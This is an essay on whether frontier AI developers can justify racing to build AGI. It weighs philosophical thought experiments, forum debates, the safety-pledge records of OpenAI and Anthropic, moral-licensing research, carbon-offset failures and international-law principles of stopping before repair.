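Glover rejects the second excuse with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as they were the week before. Similarly, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that it adds only a little risk if many companies each add a little.

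The first excuse is harder to reject, because refusing may not improve the outcome if somebody else would do exactly the same thing. But refusing can also have less obvious effects, especially on other people's decisions. A chemist who turns down a weapons job may encourage a colleague to leave, and the laboratory may then have trouble replacing both.

The best-known example of the first excuse is in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) by Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who doesn't share his objections and will probably pursue the research more enthusiastically.

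Utilitarians think people should do whatever produces the most welfare, so they would probably tell George to take the job. Williams doesn't dispute that George could slow the research down. He objects that people are especially responsible for what they themselves do, and that utilitarianism asks George to set aside the commitments that matter most to him whenever other people's plans make doing so useful.

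Someone who founds a frontier AI company has a weaker justification than George. The laboratory has one vacancy, so if George takes it, the more enthusiastic chemist can't. A new AI company adds a competitor without displacing the enthusiastic researchers at other companies.

George can also reduce the harm by doing his job badly, but a frontier developer that hopes to influence its rivals has to do the dangerous work at least as well as they do.

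George's case fits an individual employee better, because an existing company will usually hire someone else if that person declines. Carlsmith thinks that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he could still be right to work there. He expects most employees to strengthen whatever their company is already doing, which is a reason to avoid harmful companies. But a particular employee's work may do enough good to outweigh this, and he believes some safety researchers are acting rightly at companies he trusts less than Anthropic. That is plausible, but the good these employees do doesn't justify their companies' decision to join the race.

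Williams also describes a case that better supports a careful developer's decision to join the race. Jim arrives in a town where a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he finds this less obvious than a utilitarian would.

In Bernard Williams's thought experiment, Jim can save a group of villagers from execution by shooting one of them himself. He knows what will happen if he refuses, and the villagers are begging him to accept. Developers have to guess what their rivals would do without them, and they haven't asked the people they endanger. Some of those people might also have lived if the developer had stayed out, whereas the man Jim shoots would have died anyway.

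### Does a rule against racing have exceptions?

In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Samin urges Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. The discussion turned into a dispute over whether a careful company may race at all. One commenter suggested that an Anthropic employee might expect a 15% chance of doom if Anthropic built AGI and a 30% chance if another company did. On those estimates, Anthropic might reduce the risk by racing, especially if it also improved policy and other companies' safety practices.

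Another commenter replied that these figures are not enough. Anthropic would also have to get there first, and other companies might build AGI afterwards. The first problem alone makes a large difference. If Anthropic had a 25% chance of being first, the average risk would be

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%.

That is 3.75 points better than leaving the race to the others. But if Anthropic's presence made every company hurry, and this raised both the 15% and the 30% by 4 points, the average would be 30.25%, and staying out would have been slightly better.

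Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, thinks such calculations miss the point because it is wrong to compete to build something that may well kill everyone. Suppose an assassin plans to kill two people but offers to spare one if a bystander kills the other. Pace thinks a bystander who accepted would be guilty of murder, even though one fewer person would die. He also thinks that if a civilisation destroyed itself in an AI race, the most natural rule it could have followed was to neither build the machine nor compete to be first.

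Pace accepts that rules matter partly because of their consequences. People are bad at predicting all the consequences of breaking rules, so they do better by following them than by breaking them whenever a calculation seems to favor it. He compares developers who call AGI inevitable to a general who calls war inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one. Pace argues that nobody would have to build AGI in the next decade or two if governments banned large training runs.

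Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that joining the race could be justified, though he does not defend Anthropic's actual conduct. He agrees that it is bad for Anthropic to speed up AI development, but he distinguishes this from murder. If a would-be murderer does nothing, the victim lives, whereas an AI catastrophe may kill everyone even if a careful company stays out of the race. Nanda says he would consider a developer highly reckless if it were the only one that could cause extinction, because it could then remove the risk by stopping.

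He also points out that ordinary morality already makes exceptions for self-defence, consent and people forced to do terrible things. He would add one for cases where a disaster may well happen anyway and someone can make it less likely, even after allowing for overconfidence and bias. For example, he wants countries with nuclear weapons to disarm together, but doesn't think one should disarm alone.

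Nanda compares a careful developer to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. Pace answers that surgeons need the patient's consent. Nanda could reply that doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency, because they can't ask and the patient would probably agree. Unlike that patient, the public can be asked. Developers can't get everyone's agreement, but they can explain the danger plainly and let legislatures decide.

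Pace eventually says he might tolerate a developer that announced it was building a potential doomsday machine, asked the government to shut down the whole industry including itself, and lobbied hard for this. He would still consider its conduct morally murky. Nanda takes this as a sign that the two of them agree in principle and disagree only about how good the reasons must be. But a third participant in Samin's thread suggests a public warning is closer to a request for consent than to proof that racing is beneficial.

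Nanda finds that version more reasonable. He is happy to expect Anthropic to act in a way that would leave everyone much better off if all developers did the same. Amodei has not asked the government to shut the industry down, but he called in 2026 for limits on the speed of development, which counts in Anthropic's favor by that standard.

Nanda is right that an absolute ban on adding to the risk of extinction would rule out some acts that make extinction less likely overall. But Pace gives a good reason to make any exception very narrow, since the companies that would use it stand to earn billions. Employees have a similar conflict of interest. Carlsmith has decided to accept Anthropic shares for now, partly so he can donate more, but he acknowledges that they could distort his judgement about safety. Such conflicts don't make the argument for racing false, but they are a good reason for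 someone without a financial stake to check it.

### The record of Anthropic's founders

Critics in the AI safety movement argue that Anthropic's founders helped create the race they now say they must join. Several of the founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to increase the models' size more gradually.

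Amodei's reasoning was similar to the argument for a safer developer. He wanted OpenAI to get well ahead of everyone else, hold back its most capable model, and use the time to make it safe. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which Amodei had apparently not intended. According to Hao, researchers at Google and Meta then asked for more resources to build large language models, and DeepMind moved more of its own resources into them.

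Hao doubts one possible defence of the founders, that someone else would soon have built such models anyway. She argues that before ChatGPT, no other company in Silicon Valley or China was prepared to put comparable sums into the approach. If she is right, "AI is coming anyway" was a much weaker argument in 2019 than in 2025, partly because people who believed it helped to make it true in the meantime.

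Another defence, from Christiano, is that delay can make later progress more sudden. If developers hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, one of them may later use a huge number at once and produce a very capable model with little warning. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Critics reply that training larger models also increased demand for chips, so manufacturers made more of them. Nobody has measured which effect was larger, and a reckless developer could use Christiano's argument as easily as a careful one.

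Even if the critics are right about 2019, Anthropic doesn't necessarily have to leave the race now, because its rivals have the money and knowledge to continue without it. But good reasons for staying in 2026 don't justify the founders' decisions to scale up GPT-3 in 2020 or to start a new frontier company in 2021, which need their own justification. The GPT-3 episode also suggests that a safety-minded group should consider how likely it is to lose control of its plan, since OpenAI's researchers could decide how to train the model but not make the company wait to sell it.

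Anthropic's record on policy is mixed too. Samin accuses it of lobbying against regulation, including laws that would have required companies to adopt safety policies like Anthropic's. He says he can't give details of some of the lobbying conversations without revealing his source, so outsiders can't check that part of the accusation.

In 2024, Anthropic initially declined to support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so detailed rules could lock in bad ones. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Critics think this support was too weak and too late. In 2025, however, Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI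 laws, which would have benefited any company that simply wanted less regulation.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. In September 2023 it published a policy that linked stricter safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. This fits Karnofsky's argument, though OpenAI was already working on similar ideas and the British government had asked companies to publish such policies. The policies reduce risk only if they are strict enough and companies keep to them, and Anthropic has since loosened some of its commitments.

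### When every developer claims to be the safer one

Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they distrusted its leaders. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative. Each group may have been sincere, and some may have been right about the company they distrusted, but each also added a competitor to the race.

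In Gan's figures, the risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Suppose two careful companies, E and F, are each considering joining two existing labs, and that either one's research and example would lower the risk by 25 points. If both joined, the reduction would still be only 25 points, because they would teach the other labs much the same lessons.

If E joins alone, the risk falls from 53% to 50%, so E has a case for entering. If F then joins too, the risk rises to 56%, higher than if both had stayed out, so F should leave the work to E. But suppose F thinks E's safety work is worthless. F then believes the risk is 75% without F and 56% with it, so it enters. E may think the same about F. Even if each is right about the value of its own work, they can increase the risk by entering because each is wrong about the other's.

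The problem is worse if the founders may also misjudge their own work. Suppose five groups independently consider starting a safer company when none of them should, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. The chance that at least one of them enters is 67%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic one is likely to act, even if most of the others correctly judge that nobody should.

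Karnofsky and Carlsmith both argue that Anthropic can't solve the problem of racing by acting as it wishes everyone would, because reckless companies will continue regardless. This argument is strong if the other companies are reckless, but much weaker if several of them joined the race for the same reason as Anthropic, since those companies might respond to the same evidence and to one another's restraint.

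A developer that claims to be the safer one should therefore be able to say which rival it would trust enough to make its own entry unnecessary. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. A rule like this could stop E and F from both racing, but only if someone else decided which of them was safer.

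## Are promises of later safety spending kept, and do they invite more racing?

When Developer D entered the race, its safety programme was only an intention. Anyone who accepted the racing because of the programme was trusting D to carry it out years later, when D would be richer but under more pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises about future safety work, and their record gives some idea of how far to rely on D's promise.

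### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI allocated computing power quarterly, and researchers could request more in between, but these sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

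It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it never explained how it would measure the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The announcement also promised the computing power to the problem rather than the team, and OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). So in principle, OpenAI could still have kept its promise by July 2027. That reading seems generous, since OpenAI had called the team its chief research bet and was turning down the team's requests.

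The promise also became easier to keep as OpenAI grew, because it covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, not 20% of what it would have later. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of its original stock is less than 7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. A company could therefore wait until the end, keep its promise with a small share of its computing power, and leave its researchers without that power in the early years, when it would have helped most.

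### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and help it instead. It wrote that it was worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

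OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, and it would lose a great deal by saying yes. The same charter also gives it a reason to keep racing, because it says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society.

In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further" (Altman, 2026). That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a competitor. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the new principles with OpenAI's charter and found that they don't mention stepping aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether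 the company considers itself bound by it. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, so he could clarify whether the commitment to step aside still holds.

Some of OpenAI's other commitments are harder to drop. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* reports that in October 2025 the company reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it become a more conventional for-profit company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the agreement, notes that OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety decisions. A committee of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI can also require the company to reduce risks. These terms don't set an amount for safety spending, but OpenAI can't change them just by publishing a new web page.

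### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. It set capability thresholds, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model passed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic kept an important part of this promise. It developed programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) writes that the policy led it to develop these safeguards and that the cost was reasonable.

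Anthropic also changed its safety commitments along the way. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month in which the stricter safeguards took effect, it decided that its security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company was correcting the rule or making it easier to meet. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic for the safeguards and for its influence on rivals' policies, but adds that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

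Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
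- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".
- If careful companies paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

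According to Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports another reason, from Karnofsky, who said the old commitments had created pressure to play down models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. This applies to many promises of this kind, because a company that has to stop if it finds its model is dangerous has a strong reason to avoid finding that.

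Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepts that Anthropic may not make things worse by releasing a dangerous model when its rivals are doing the same. He objects to its claim that it "cannot" commit to certain safeguards alone, and thinks "will not" would be more accurate. He is right, at least about pausing, because Anthropic could pause by itself and its real claim is that doing so would achieve too little. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it stops while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy before it did, which avoided breaking its promise, so nobody can now know whether it would have kept it.

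Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on the competition. If it clearly leads in building a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match them, and delay if it has to. If just one competitor has found a better safeguard that is no more expensive, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

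Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then. In April it clarified that it might pause in other circumstances. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports. In July it reduced the number of employees who must see the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. The delays it announced later in 2026 show that a company may still stop after giving up a general promise to do so, but D's critics could hardly have relied on that in advance.

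### Why competition strains these promises

Suppose D promises to move half its computing power to safety research in year three, which will delay its next model by two months. Breaking the promise would cost D $5 billion through resignations and bad publicity. If its nearest rival is six months behind then, D can keep the promise, still release first, and lose little. If the rival is one month behind, keeping the promise would give the rival first place, which is worth $20 billion, so D would be $15 billion better off breaking it.

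A promise like this fails when the race is close, which is also when companies have the strongest reasons to cut their testing. Suppose D's racing adds 3 percentage points of risk in a close race and 1 point otherwise, and the two are equally likely, so it adds 2 points on average. Suppose also that the promised research would cancel all the added risk. If D kept its promise half the time at random, it would remove 1 point on average. If D keeps its promise only when the race isn't close, it still does so half the time, but it removes only half a point on average, a quarter of what it adds.

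Anthropic's new policy openly follows the same pattern by promising to delay when the company's lead is large enough to allow it. This condition makes the promise more believable, and it is reasonable if a pause by a company without such a lead would achieve little. The promise to match competitors resembles the arrangement in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm keeps to a safe pace as long as the other does. But it applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, so one competitor without them would release Anthropic from it.

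A joint promise would remove much of the pressure to break it, since no company would fall behind the others by keeping it. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it limits what competitors may agree to, and Amodei has asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Yildirim notes that the companies' worries about antitrust have made many people suspicious of their motives. The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement to slow down could also keep prices high and new competitors out.

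D could also irrevocably give the money to an independent fund before it starts racing, which would leave it nothing to decide in year three. If D can't afford this until racing has made it rich, it could give the fund shares in D instead, but the fund would then benefit financially if D won the race.

### Does the prospect of making amends lead to worse conduct?

Even a promise that D keeps could do harm if it encourages D to race harder in the meantime. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for a tendency to behave worse after doing something good. In an influential experiment by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), a few dozen students wrote stories about themselves using either flattering words such as "generous" or neutral ones. The researchers then invited them to give to charity. Students who had used the flattering words gave $1.07 on average, and those who had used the neutral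 words gave $2.71.

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with about 7,400 participants and found that people who had done a good deed then behaved worse than people who hadn't, by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the effect is real, the average person who has done a good deed behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't.

There are good reasons to doubt that the licensing effect is this large. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the average across published studies tends to be too high. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this using two methods. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is practically zero. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to reproduce Sachdeva and colleagues' result and failed each time. A more recent meta-analysis by Rotella and colleagues (2025) found considerably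 more licensing when participants knew that other people could see what they did. This suggests that licensing depends partly on having a good reputation with others, and not only on feeling good about oneself.

Most of these studies look at good deeds that people have already done, whereas D has only planned one. In *Prospective Moral Licensing*, Cascio and Plant (2015) studied planned good deeds and found that participants who expected to take part in a fundraiser or give blood were more willing to give racially biased answers in the meantime. This is the closest parallel to D in this literature, but it deserves similar caution because it comes from the same period as the original studies that later researchers could not reproduce.

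Companies and their employees may behave differently from students. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 people for a short online job transcribing text and told some of them that the employer was giving money to charity. They report that this increased the number of workers who shirked by about 20%, equivalent to a rise from 10 workers in 100 to 12. Further versions of the experiment pointed to moral licensing as the cause.

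An engineer at D who knows that the company spends billions on safety might similarly feel less need to repeat a tedious test. But List and Momeni's workers did a brief job for strangers, and they cheated only their employer. An engineer who skips a test may endanger her own family, and D may have hired her because she takes safety seriously. The experiment can't show that D's staff are becoming careless, but it gives D a reason to check.

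In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (2012), Kotchen and Moon used 15 years of ratings for nearly 3,000 publicly traded American companies, covering both harmful conduct, such as pollution, and good works. Companies that did more harm went on to do more good, especially in industries under close public scrutiny. When the harm concerned the environment, human rights or local communities, companies tended to do good in the same area. When it concerned how the company was run, they mostly did good in other areas instead of improving their management.

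This looks a lot like D, which did harm first and set up its programme later. It also suggests that a developer criticised for racing may prefer funding something generous to changing its decision to race. But Kotchen and Moon show that harm leads to good works, not that companies do more harm because they expect to make up for it. A smaller study of 49 large American companies, by Ormiston and Wong (2013), comes closer to the second claim. Companies that had done more good went on to do more harm, particularly if their chief executives cared about appearing moral. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered so few companies and was not an experiment.

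D's executives could also race harder without deceiving themselves, if other people accept safety spending as an excuse. Suppose D would lose $5 billion in staff and customers by racing openly, and a $2 billion safety programme would keep them all. The programme would then make racing $3 billion cheaper.

Gneezy and Rustichini describe a similar effect in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it did not fall after the fine was abolished. The parents seem to have concluded that they could pay to be late. A bigger fine might have worked, but the result suggests that tolerating racing in return for a modest payment could encourage more of it.

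### Setting the offset higher

In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that licensing is a reason to offset, because people already excuse their own bad behavior after doing something good. If they paid automatically for every dubious act, such as buying clothes from a sweatshop, the payments would also cover any extra wrongs they allowed themselves. With each payment set at the cost of the harm plus 5% or 10%, they would do more good overall the worse they behaved.

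Suppose D planned to add 2 percentage points of risk, but its safety programme makes the executives less careful and they add 2.4. If the programme removes only the 2 points D planned to add, the risk ends at 10.4%. Levy's scheme would remove the 2.4 points plus a tenth of that, or 2.64 points in total, and bring the risk down to 9.76%. So licensing alone doesn't make offsetting fail if the offset grows with the harm.

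An automatic payment would also solve much of the problem of broken promises. D could sign a contract that sends a fixed share of its revenue to an independent fund, whatever its competitors are doing.

But the scheme works only if D can measure the harm. If D underestimates its contribution by a quarter, it will think it has added 1.8 points when it has added 2.4. With a margin of a tenth, it will remove 1.98, which leaves the risk at 10.42%. It would need a margin of a third to cover the mistake, and people who are licensing themselves are especially likely to make mistakes in their own favor. D may also be unable to run a large enough safety programme. A shopper can always send a charity another $10, but the break-even calculation included cases where all of D's research computing would not have been enough.

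Levy would exclude some acts from offsetting, such as assault, because people shouldn't give themselves any kind of permission to commit them. His scheme is for private individuals with doubtful habits, and exposing the whole world to a catastrophe seems closer to assault than to buying a cheap shirt. His argument is more useful to D as a way to limit the damage. If the executives are going to feel better about racing anyway, it is better that they also spend money on safety.

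### Lessons from carbon credits

The largest existing offset market is the one for carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it.

Probst and colleagues (2024) examined how many credits represent real reductions, in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They combined existing studies that compared projects with what would probably have happened without them. The studies covered 2,346 projects and almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. Less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions, with large differences between types of project:

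| Type of project | Share of credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Supplying cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind farms in China | no statistically significant reduction |
| Better forest management in the United States | no statistically significant reduction |

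The other four fifths of credits might be better or worse, since researchers did not choose these projects at random. But later work is not much more encouraging. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel and colleagues (2025) found that at least 52% of the credits they studied from Indian wind farms went to projects that developers would very probably have built anyway. In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that most of the problems are too deep for better rules to solve.

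If D's programme delivered 16% of what D claimed, it would lower the risk by 0.32 percentage points instead of 2. Nobody knows what share of its claimed benefit safety spending really delivers. It could be much higher or lower than 16%, depending partly on which of the carbon market's failures also affect safety spending.

The wind farms failed on additionality, the requirement that an offset bring about something that wouldn't have happened anyway. Safety spending could easily fail in the same way. D would have fixed many faults in its models just to satisfy customers, and the law requires it to do other work. California, New York and the European Union, for example, now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer there can't count such a framework as an offset. If D hires researchers who would otherwise have done equally good safety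 work at a university, the world gains very little. A grant to a laboratory that would have closed without it is much easier to count as an offset.

A forest offset also has to be permanent, because the carbon returns to the air if the trees burn. California makes forest projects put some credits into a reserve against such losses. Badgley and colleagues (2022) estimated that within ten years, wildfires had used up at least 95% of the part of the reserve meant to cover a century of fires.

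Safety research has an advantage here because a published discovery remains available. OpenAI's Superalignment team released a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and researchers could still build on it after OpenAI disbanded the team. But teams, monitoring and company policies last only as long as the company maintains them, and a safeguard can stop working when a more capable model replaces the one it was designed for. D therefore can't pay for monitoring once and count it as a permanent offset, though it may be able to do that with a discovery.

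Reductions in AI risk will probably be harder to verify than reductions in carbon emissions. Satellites can show whether a forest is still standing, yet owners of carbon-offset projects have claimed far larger savings than they achieved. No instrument measures catastrophic risk. Outsiders could check how many chips ran safety experiments last quarter, which would have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge, but they couldn't tell from that how much the experiments reduced risk.

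Carbon projects also usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose business if they are strict. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for the same conflict of interest among 473 factories in Gujarat. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The same arrangement could work for AI companies, at least for facts an auditor can check. Anthropic selects the experts who review its risk reports, subject to the Trust's approval. That approval provides some protection, but much less than random assignment and payment by someone else would.

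Credits for destroying HFC-23 did best in the table, but Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that some Russian plants produced more waste gas than ever once they could earn credits by destroying it. D has no such incentive as long as it pays for its own safety programme and nobody rewards it for the result. But if a regulator allowed companies to race provided they cancelled part of the risk they had planned to add, D could announce a more reckless plan than it meant to carry out and take credit for abandoning it.

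## What does a developer that has already added to the race owe?

Suppose Developer D's chief executive accepts that the company wronged people by racing, which added 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and asks what it should do now. If D stopped racing today, its rivals would feel less pressure, and the chance might fall from 12% to 11%. The other percentage point D added would remain, because investors have already paid for the rivals' data centres and the rivals have got used to shorter tests.

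D could instead keep racing and run its safety programme, which would lower the chance to 10%, or stop racing and run the programme, which would lower it to 9%. The chief executive may think D owes only the programme, because it lowers the chance more than stopping alone would, but D could do both. International lawyers have considered whether a wrongdoer may choose between stopping and repairing.

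### Stopping comes before repair

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out what a state owes after it breaks an international obligation. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's members, who are legal experts. The articles are not a treaty and don't apply to companies, but international courts often rely on them, and the reasoning behind them is easy to apply to D.

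The articles treat stopping a wrongful act and repairing the injury as separate duties. Under Article 30, a state must stop an ongoing wrongful act and offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances require them. Under Article 31, it must make full reparation for the injury. Article 29 adds that the state must still meet its original obligation, so making reparation for one breach doesn't entitle it to commit another.

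In 1980, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the American embassy staff it was holding in Tehran, and separately held that Iran owed the United States reparation. Paying fair compensation for each day of detention would not have entitled Iran to keep the hostages. By the same reasoning, D's programme can't replace the duty to stop, even if it reduces the risk more than stopping would.

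The Commission's commentary adds that a state need not restore the original situation if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit, but that this limit does not apply to the duty to stop. D might therefore be excused from buying back every chip others ordered because of its success, but it could not keep racing just because stopping was expensive.

A state that owes reparation should first restore the situation that existed before the wrong, then pay for any remaining financial damage, and then give "satisfaction" for whatever neither of these can put right, for example by admitting the breach, expressing regret or apologising. For D, restoring the situation would mean lowering the same danger for the same people before anyone is hurt. D could pay users whom its models had already injured, but it could offer only an acknowledgement to people who lived with the risk and died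 of something else before it was reduced.

An acknowledgement can matter even when nothing else is possible. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland in 1985, killing a photographer. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years, but brought them home early. The three years had passed when a tribunal ruled in 1990, so the tribunal did not order France to send them back. It publicly declared that France had broken its obligations and treated that declaration as legal satisfaction for New Zealand.

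The commentary also distinguishes assurances, which are usually only words, from guarantees, which involve something more, such as preventive measures. D would give an assurance by promising never again to shorten its tests to match a rival's release date, and a guarantee by giving outside auditors the power to delay its releases. Since AI companies have dropped safety pledges before, the people D endangered have good reason to ask for a guarantee.

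### Offsetting only what is left

Regulators use a similar order for damage to nature. A builder must avoid damage where possible, minimise what it can't avoid, restore the site afterwards, and offset only the damage that remains. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, requires this of the projects it funds.

Suppose a new road would destroy 10 hectares of woodland. Moving the route saves 6 hectares, narrowing the road saves 2, and the builder can replant 1 afterwards. The builder then has to offset only the last hectare by creating woodland elsewhere. If it instead fells all 10 and plants 10 elsewhere, the total area of woodland is the same, but it has skipped the rerouting, narrowing and replanting it was supposed to do first.

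One reason for this order is that the earlier steps are more reliable. A wood that nobody cuts down will probably be there next year, whereas a newly planted one takes decades to grow and may die. Similarly, D can be fairly sure that a model it never builds won't make its rivals hurry, but much less sure that a research grant will remove as much risk as building the model would add.

Some losses also cannot be offset. England requires most new developments to leave wildlife habitat at least 10% better off, but it excludes ancient woodland from this calculation because nobody can recreate it in a reasonable time. Losing human control of an AI system could be a loss of this kind.

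Always putting avoidance before offsets can waste money. If avoiding the last 0.1 points of risk would cost D $20 billion, and $1 billion of research would remove 0.3 points, insisting on avoidance seems perverse. Rules for builders therefore usually ask them to avoid damage only where this is feasible. But Phalan and colleagues argued in 2018 that builders often fail to avoid damage despite many laws and voluntary standards that tell them to. An AI company that decides for itself whether slowing down is feasible is similarly tempted to move straight to the offset.

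Builders also normally need permission before they start, and a planning authority can refuse it, whereas nobody gave D permission to endanger the public. The order for damage to nature is therefore more useful for deciding what D should do about its next model than for excusing what it did with the last one.

### Sharing the burden

D did not create the race alone, so it also needs to know how much of the repair is its responsibility. The political philosopher David Miller, in *Distributing responsibilities*, asks who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right when many people are connected to it. Dzah lists six connections from Miller's later book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007):

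- causing the situation
- being morally to blame for it
- producing it through one's own choices, even without being to blame ("outcome responsibility")
- benefiting from it
- being able to put it right
- belonging to the same community as the people who need help

This approach helps with a race like the one between Gan's five labs, where each lab could deny that it had made any difference. Each lab chose to race, probably profited from it, and is able to help, so none could avoid responsibility altogether.

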